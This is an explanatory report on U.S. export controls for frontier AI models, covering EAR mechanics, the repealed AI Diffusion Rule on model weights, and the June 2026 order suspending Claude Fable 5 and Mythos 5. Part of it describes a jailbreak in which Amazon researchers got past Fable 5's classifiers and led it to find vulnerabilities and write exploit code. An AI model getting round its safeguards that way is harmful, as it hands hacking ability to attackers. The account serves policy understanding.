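# U.S. export controls on frontier AI models: how access was restricted, restored and aimed at particular uses

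## What is an export control, and how can it apply to an AI model?

On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign users at short notice. It disabled both models for everyone, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounted on Mondaq.

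An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge to other countries, or to particular people and for particular purposes there. Governments apply such limits to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items and some military ones. *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of BIS's regulations, lists other agencies with related responsibilities: the State Department controls arms, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers reactor parts.

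BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS, the EAR reflect how far the government has used its authority and do not define the limits of that authority, so the statute may permit controls that the regulations do not yet contain. A new control can therefore fail because Congress never granted the power or because BIS never wrote it into the regulations. ECRA also lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security, and Commerce invoked that provision in the June 2026 order.

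### From item to license

Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may export without a license unless the regulations expressly require one. BIS says that "a relatively small percentage" of regulated exports need a license application. Exporters work through a sequence of tests to find out whether a transaction needs one.

The first step is to determine jurisdiction, meaning whether the item is "subject to the EAR". Everything located in the United States is subject to the EAR, as is every U.S.-origin item anywhere in the world. Some foreign-made goods are too, either because they contain more than a set proportion of controlled American content (10 or 25 percent of their value in most cases, depending on the destination) or because they are the direct product of certain American technology, software or factory equipment. There are several exclusions, and the one for published information matters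 most for AI. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean an item needs a license, only that BIS's other rules can apply to it.

Next, the exporter classifies the item using BIS's Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control. ECCN 6A007, for instance, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. Companies classify their own items and are responsible for any mistakes, but they may ask BIS for a ruling, which it must give. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, which BIS's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide for exporters, describes as a "basket". BIS can also give a new kind of item a temporary number in the 0Y521 series while it decides on a permanent entry.

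Whether an item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For listed items, the exporter looks up the reason for control on a grid called the Country Chart, where an X beside the destination means that a license is required. The chart does not cover EAR99 items, but they are still subject to the rules on embargoed countries, end users and end uses. For example, an American firm can sell an office chair to almost anyone abroad without a license, but it needs one if it knows that the buyer is Russian military intelligence, because the restriction on that customer covers any item subject to the EAR.

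BIS can then grant or deny the license. Some transactions do not need one because they qualify for a license exception, which is a standing permission for exports that meet published conditions. These exceptions mostly lift requirements that come from the Control List and the Country Chart, and seldom lift those based on the end user or end use. The likelihood of approval also varies by rule. BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence restriction with a presumption of denial, which makes that license requirement close to a ban.

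### What counts as an export

The EAR cover four kinds of movement, two of which cross no border. An example shows three of them. Suppose a company in Ohio makes a sensor and BIS controls the technical drawings. If the company emails the drawings to a customer in Germany, that is an export, which is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the German customer forwards them to a plant in Brazil, that is a reexport, from one foreign country to another. If the customer instead passes them to a different firm in Munich, or puts them to a new use, that is an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

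A deemed export happens inside the United States, for example when the Ohio company shows the drawings to an engineer in its own office who is an Indian citizen on a temporary visa. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, in this case India. The rule does not apply to U.S. citizens, permanent residents or people with the legal status of "protected individuals," according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. It covers technology and source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer executes.

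A deemed export requires a "release", which BIS defines as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either. Two related provisions also depend on whether a person can get access to the contents. A company may send or store unclassified technology abroad without this counting as an export if strong end-to-end encryption keeps everyone but the intended recipient from reading it and the company does not deliberately store it in one of a group of restricted countries. Someone who hands over a password, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release, needs the same permission as someone who hands over the technology.

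### Model weights and hosted access

An AI company can supply a model to a foreign customer in two ways, and the rules above fit one much better than the other.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored as files. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Sending the weights to Germany looks much like emailing the sensor drawings, because the recipient keeps a copy that the sender cannot take back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. BIS has written an ECCN for the weights of advanced closed models, 4E091, but the National Law Review reports that the agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created it. While that rule goes unenforced, a company's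 unpublished weights are subject mainly to the end-user and end-use rules, which do not depend on the list.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. A user types a prompt into an app, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface, and the model returns an answer. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to identify anything except the answer that has left the country. BIS long treated comparable arrangements as services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. Commerce took the opposite view of access in the June 2026 order, and lawyers dispute whether the law allows it.

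Hosted access to a model is easier to cut off than a downloaded copy of its weights, but harder to bring under the existing definition of an export. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's own machines, so the provider can refuse a customer, watch for abuse or close an account on the day it is told to. Nobody has that control over a copy of the weights that is already on a disk in another country.

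### Published information and open-weight models

Unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone has published it, which means making it available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. BIS's examples include subscriptions open to any buyer, public libraries, open conferences and postings on websites that anyone can visit. A similar exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend and are free to publish.

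On its face, the exclusion covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once the developer has posted the weights on the public internet, they fall outside the EAR, so there is no need to classify them or consult the Country Chart. A company's weights are therefore subject to export control while it keeps them private, but would largely cease to be if it published them.

The exclusion for published weights has limits. It requires that the developer put no restrictions on further dissemination, so a company that offers a download but forbids users to pass it on has a weaker claim to the exclusion. BIS has also made exceptions before, keeping certain published encryption software subject to the EAR, along with files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine that makes gun parts. Those precedents suggest that the agency could narrow the exclusion for some weights by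 regulation, though it would face a free-speech objection. Harvard Law Review interprets the exclusion as an expression of First Amendment values. Even when weights are excluded, what BIS calls General Prohibition Seven bars U.S. persons from knowingly supporting the making of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, including with items that are not subject to the EAR.

These points matter because downloadable models are not far behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July 2026, evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a U.S. government laboratory, judged it comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, the National Law Review reported.

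### How a government can limit access

American officials have four main instruments for keeping a model, or the means to build one, from particular users.

- A public rule changes the EAR for every exporter at once. BIS can put one into force without first inviting comment, as it did in January 2026 for advanced chips bound for China.
- With an is-informed letter, BIS tells a named company that it needs a license for specified transactions, and it need not publish the letter.
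- An entity listing puts a person, company or address on a public list, after which exporters need a license to send it the items that BIS specifies.
- A request to the company creates no license requirement: officials ask a developer to delay or narrow a release, and the developer decides whether to agree.

The is-informed letter takes its name from the regulations, which in several places allow BIS to "inform" a company that a license requirement now applies to it. The clause that Commerce used in June 2026 comes from BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in China, Russia or certain other countries, even if the item is not on the Control List.

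The government likes these letters because they are fast. *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023) gives the example of letters that BIS sent to chip companies in 2022, weeks before it issued its October rule on sales to China. In April 2025, a letter restricting sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China led the company to take a $5.5 billion charge. The National Law Review notes that the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's own filing to investors. A public rule applies to all competitors, but the lawyer in the 2023 article objected that the letters do not treat companies equally and that the items they cover appear on no control list.

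According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, generally decides who goes on the Entity List, and a listed party can apply in writing to be removed. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June 2026 letter and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

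AI companies have their own controls, called safeguards, which officials increasingly take into account. These are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. For example, a developer can train a model to decline requests for working attack code and run a second program that blocks any that the model fails to decline. Safeguards allow or block requests based on the task, whereas an export license depends largely on where the user is, who they are and what they will do with the item. Safeguards are much more dependable on a hosted model, since someone who has the weights can retrain the model or leave out the filters.

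Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that are withheld from the public. For example, a model might help a hospital's security team find flaws in its own network but refuse the same help to an anonymous customer. Commerce adopted a version of this two weeks after the June order, when it exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model's use by a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

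## What did the first U.S. rule on model weights do, and why was it dropped?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first U.S. export control on model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, and placed a similar requirement on the chips needed to train them. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which meant it took effect on 13 January, before the public had commented, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS deleted the control on weights.

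### Why BIS chose to control weights

BIS's reasoning started from how developers build models. A developer writes the model's architecture in code, then trains it, which adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. Without the trained weights, the program produces nonsense. Other people can often find the architecture in published work or reconstruct it, but weights are much harder to reproduce because, according to BIS, training an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more.

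BIS also worried about what happens after a leak. Weights are ordinary computer files, so a thief who gets one copy can immediately send it anywhere, and whoever receives it can more easily remove the safeguards. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization, which could gain permanent access to everything the model can do.

A foreign government can get a powerful model by obtaining the weights or by training its own, so BIS paired the control on weights with limits on chips. For chips, it sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy them with few restrictions, China and other countries under U.S. arms embargoes remained under a near-ban, and the rest of the world got quotas. Companies in that last group could apply for larger quotas if they met security standards. BIS set the larger quotas about twelve months behind the computing clusters it expected frontier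 developers to need, so that buyers could train good models but not the best ones.

### Which weights needed a license

BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation.

BIS called the amount of computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not claim that models become dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations. It chose that number partly because a lower one would have achieved little, since developers had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign companies offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make it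 significantly easier to do things that threaten national security.

Open-weight models were exempt, however large. This followed from the general exclusion for published technology, but BIS also gave practical reasons. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. For example, small research groups use them to study safety, and small companies have built many of the leading translation apps on them.

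People often train open-weight models further for their own purposes, and BIS did not want a modest amount of extra training to subject the resulting model to export controls. A developer could therefore train a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations and keep the new weights private without needing an export license. The allowance could grow as open-weight models improved.

BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. To use this exemption, a company compared the number of operations in its training run with the number needed to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. It could make the comparison itself or ask BIS for a ruling.

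### Counting the operations

Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation with a common rule of thumb:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to produce an output and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those "active" parameters count.

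Training a closed model with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is over the threshold, so the model's weights would need a license. Training a model with 5 × 10^10 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens would take an estimated 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, even though it is trained on more text.

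The count doesn't measure how well the developer used the computation. If the first company found a training method that needed half as many operations for the same result, its next model would be just as capable at 6 × 10^25 and would need no license. BIS observed that closed-model developers had private techniques for getting more out of the same computation, and it claimed a general link between computation and performance only for "a fixed model architecture".

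A developer can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate answers written by a large one. This can pass on some of the large model's abilities. Suppose the large model in the example writes 10^12 tokens and the small one trains on them. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter per token, and the extra training takes 3 × 10^23. Adding the small model's original training brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold. That total includes the operations used to write the text, which BIS might have treated as data preparation and not counted.

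The threshold also does not count computation that a model uses after training. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they tend to do better when they work for longer. The large model in the example uses about 2 × 10^15 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. Someone who holds the weights can use the extra computation, or run the model many times and keep the best answer, without changing the training count.

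### Who could receive the weights

The requirement applied to every country, but BIS created a license exception for some recipients. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the regulations in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the favored places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

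The most important factor was where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. The table shows how the rule applies to an American developer that wants to send covered weights to various customers.

| Recipient's headquarters | Where the weights would go | What the developer needed |
|---|---|---|
| France | France | No license, if the facility met the security standards |
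| France | Brazil | No license, if the facility met the security standards |
| Brazil | Brazil | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| Brazil | France | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| France | China | A license, which BIS was likely to refuse |

The facility had to meet demanding security standards. It had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used. It had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them, so that nobody could slowly copy the whole file. An outside assessor had to certify the site every year against federal security standards, and the operator had to vet staff and run a program to detect insider threats. AGORA's copy also includes a ban on windows in server rooms.

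BIS also waived the license requirement for deemed exports to foreign staff who were permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the other listed places. An Indian engineer at a Californian laboratory, for example, could keep working with controlled weights.

The control also reached some models that foreign companies trained abroad. BIS did this with a new foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that brings some foreign-made goods under the EAR. It treated advanced chips and servers as "major components" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. If an Indian company trained a closed model in Mumbai with 2 × 10^26 operations on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights would also be subject to the EAR. The company would need a U.S. license to send them to its own branch in Dubai, but could send them to a French company in Paris under the exception.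 BIS told American cloud providers that training such a model for a customer based outside the listed places was a warning sign, and that they should ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

The rule put no new restrictions on hosted access, so a customer in Brazil could still use a covered model without holding its weights. BIS wanted people around the world to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in a few well-guarded places.

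### The arguments for and against

BIS based its case on the risks of theft and diversion. Diversion occurs when a lawful buyer passes an item to someone who could not legally buy it. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and it argued that weights would be easier to divert because they are easier to copy. It cited no case of frontier model weights being stolen or diverted. The argument is still reasonable, because a government that waits for a theft before acting cannot recover the stolen weights.

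The rule was better suited to preventing diversion than theft. A license requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the weights leave, but it does not stop a hacker from stealing them. The storage standards would have made theft harder at sites abroad, but a company that kept its weights only in the United States did not have to meet them because it did not need a license.

Foreign governments objected to the ranking of countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favored list, and Poland, Portugal and Greece were among those left off. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it complained that the Biden administration had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export-control risks. BIS had chosen the favored places because they had safeguards against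 diversion and companies likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Other countries could have their chip quotas doubled if they gave Washington security assurances.

That offer did not help with weights. A Polish company would still have faced a presumption of denial, even if Poland had given the assurances and the company had built a secure data center. Polish customers could have used the model on a server run by an American or French company, but Polish firms could not have held a copy. The objection is therefore stronger for weights than for chips, although it affects fewer companies because developers of closed models rarely share their weights.

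Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes protests from companies as well as allies before the May 2025 announcement. The control on weights would have mainly burdened American developers that serve foreign customers. BIS accepted that these developers might need to store models abroad to provide good service, but each storage site would have had to meet the security standards and belong to a company from a listed place. BIS answered that the control applied only to frontier models and left the "vast majority" of AI technology alone. It also gave operators until January 2026 to meet the storage standards.

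A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more developers pass 10^26 operations, including some whose models are no longer exceptional. BIS tried to address this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so that older models would be freed from controls as open ones caught up. Judging by GLM-5.2, open-weight models were about six months behind closed ones by July 2026, so the exemption might have freed many closed models within a year.

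But BIS defined the exemption by the number of training operations, so better training methods could have kept it from working as intended. Suppose a closed model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and open-weight developers then learned to match it with 5 × 10^25. An adversary would have no reason to steal the closed model, but on a literal reading its weights would still need a license because it was trained with more operations than the open model. The threshold also could not fall automatically, so BIS would have had to write a new rule to control a dangerous closed model that needed only 5 × 10^25 operations.

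### From non-enforcement to repeal

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement. In the meantime, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the existing rule, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Commerce called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. Commerce was objecting to the whole rule, which mostly concerned chips, and its objections do not address BIS's earlier argument that a single stolen copy of the weights could do lasting damage.

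A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the text of the rule, including ECCN 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it for themselves. BIS began to prepare a repeal and sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026, according to the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The government's published agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, so the control on weights might have survived. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

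Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to submit it to Congress before it took effect. Commerce replied that it had only begun a process and had told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal but not for the refusal to enforce. It found that Commerce was "operating as though the rule has been rescinded" while the rule remained legally in effect, and that the announcement counted as a rule. The decision concerned the duty to report to Congress and did not order BIS to start enforcing.

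BIS formally repealed the earlier rule through an interim final rule that it published and put into force on 19 November 2026. The new rule was mainly meant to restrict remote access to advanced chips by companies based in China and certain other countries. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's announcement, which described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

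Another law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), lists what BIS removed: ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights, the license exception for favored countries and the program for approved data centers. The firm treats the repeal as completing what BIS announced in May 2025 and gives no separate reason for ending the control on weights. BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule's provisions on chips. According to Morrison Foerster, these include the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturers.

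### What controls weights now

Neither Holland & Knight nor Morrison Foerster mentions a new classification for model weights to replace 4E091. Unpublished weights therefore fall into EAR99 unless another entry on the Commerce Control List describes them. An American company generally does not need a license to send EAR99 weights to an ordinary commercial customer in France or India. Only the rules on embargoes, end users and end uses still apply.

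Under the Diffusion Rule, the developer usually had to show that a recipient was safe before the weights left the country. Now it needs a license only if one of the remaining rules requires it. The foreign company that trains a model in Mumbai has gained even more freedom, because using American chips no longer by itself makes its weights subject to U.S. jurisdiction.

BIS can also still use an is-informed letter, as Commerce did in June 2026, when 4E091 was in the regulations but not enforced. The June 2026 order also covered hosted access, which the Diffusion Rule had deliberately left unrestricted.

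## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. In a letter to Anthropic dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a license requirement on both models. He relaxed it for Mythos 5 in a second letter on 26 June and withdrew it altogether in a third on 30 June. Commerce sent the letters privately, but reporters obtained copies, and Bloomberg published the first on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review. Anthropic gave its own account in public posts. The hours before the first letter are the least documented, and most of what is known about them comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

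### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Its launch post describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place when separate AI systems called classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model through distillation. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program it had started in April to help organizations that run important software find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

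The two models performed similarly on most work outside cybersecurity. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

Officials cared about jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model. Someone who fully bypassed Fable 5's classifiers would have Mythos 5's hacking abilities through a product that anyone could buy. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it probably could not rule this out. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

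The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic said that in the preceding weeks it had worked with U.S. officials, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Another person close to the company made the weaker claim to Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

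### Amazon's report

On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how to jailbreak Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources from both sides. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem himself after hearing about it from one of his security researchers. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon told Axios only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

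In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, Anthropic confirmed where the report came from. It said Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous this was.

They also gave different accounts of Friday, 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side under his own name. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw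 the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets his account against Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a similar report from Politico that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

Neither of Anthropic's two posts about the order mentions such a request. But the Anthropic source told Axios about the 90-minute deadline, so sources on both sides agree that officials asked for a takedown before they used export law. Fable 5 was still online when the letter arrived. The two sides disagree about how much time and evidence Anthropic had. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if it had moved to fix the problem or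 pause access. The Anthropic source said Amodei and others had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same things.

### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick addressed it to Amodei. Its main provision required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The requirement expressly included deemed exports and was to last "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply and warned that failure to comply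 would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", a phrase Reuters quoted from its own copy of the letter.

Anthropic said the order covered every "foreign national", but the letter used the legal term "foreign person". That term excludes permanent residents, as the deemed-export rule does, and includes companies and other organizations not incorporated in the United States. The order also applied to Anthropic's own staff, so the company needed a license to let an engineer on a temporary visa use a model the engineer might have helped build. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the model's weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

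Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he gave no technical evidence. He cited two provisions of export law, and lawyers have since disputed whether they apply to a hosted model. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The restrictions were also far broader than the stated concern, covering users in Canada and Japan as much as those in China. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries on its own.

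### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Under the terms of Lutnick's letter, an American in Texas could have kept using Fable 5. But the requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it disabled both models for all users. Axios reported that people had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

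Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would not have excluded foreign persons inside the United States. A connection from a Canadian working in Seattle on a temporary visa looks the same as one from an American colleague. Business accounts add another difficulty, because a company may connect a model to its own software for employees or customers to use, and the provider may not know who typed each request. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5, had employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026).

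Anthropic said it could not sort its users, and it plausibly could not have done so in one evening. With more time, it might have asked users for identity documents, or reopened access first for companies that could vouch for their staff. Leaving the models running while it built such a system was risky, because getting a few cases wrong could have brought criminal penalties. Applying for licenses would not have helped quickly either, because the letter called for individual licenses and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

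Anthropic complied but publicly called the order disproportionate and the matter a misunderstanding. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could not release new models. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having such a power. Days earlier, Amodei had written in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. But the company argued that the power should come from a statute and follow a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

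### Two weeks of talks

Anthropic and the administration were already at odds. In March, after tense talks over the use of Anthropic's AI in warfare, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued over the label, according to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald.

On Sunday, 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to remove the new order's restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce the next day. A person close to the company told Reuters that the two sides had met almost every day since the government first made contact.

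On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before sending the order. They also asked what would have to happen for Commerce to rescind the order, and who would decide. The members requested answers by 26 June, which was also the day of Lutnick's second letter.

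Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and one of its co-founders, helped lead the talks and met Lutnick in person. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, and that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns. Lutnick addressed his next two letters to Brown.

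### The letter of 26 June

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Under the new terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to the organizations listed in the attached Annex A or to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again.

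The restrictions still applied to organizations that Lutnick had not listed. He wrote that the remaining requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the wider restrictions if circumstances changed.

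The exemption for foreign employees was the most useful part for the organizations on the list. The first letter did not require a license for American staff in the United States, but a bank with both American and foreign security analysts would have had to keep them apart. Once such a bank was on the list, Anthropic could give the whole team access without checking anyone's nationality.

The size of the list is less certain. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, put the number at more than 100 U.S. institutions, including major companies and government agencies. An unnamed source gave Reuters a similar figure, in a report carried by Hiru News. Anthropic described those on the list as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By any of these descriptions, the list was shorter than Project Glasswing's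 earlier membership, through which about 200 firms had access to Mythos models at the start of June. It also left out Glasswing's foreign partners. Semafor reported that U.S. officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

The letter left Fable 5 under the full restriction, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5, which came back. This is understandable, because Commerce could check a list of about a hundred organizations but not Fable 5's users, who could be anyone. But it shows that officials were not yet willing to rely on Fable 5's safeguards to keep those users from its hacking abilities.

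Reporters could not find out what Anthropic had done to satisfy the Commerce Department. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, but gave no details. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on the same day, at the administration's request.

### The letter of 30 June

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. According to the letter, as quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), a license was "no longer required" for any export, reexport or in-country transfer, including deemed exports. The order had lasted 18 days. Commerce ended it by removing the license requirement, first in part and then entirely, rather than by granting licenses, so it left no public example of a successful application.

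The table shows when Anthropic needed a license under each letter.

| Model and user | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, foreign staff of organizations in Annex A | License | No license | No license |
| Mythos 5, all other foreign persons outside Anthropic | License | License | No license |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's own foreign staff | License | No license | No license |
| Fable 5, any foreign person | License | License | No license |

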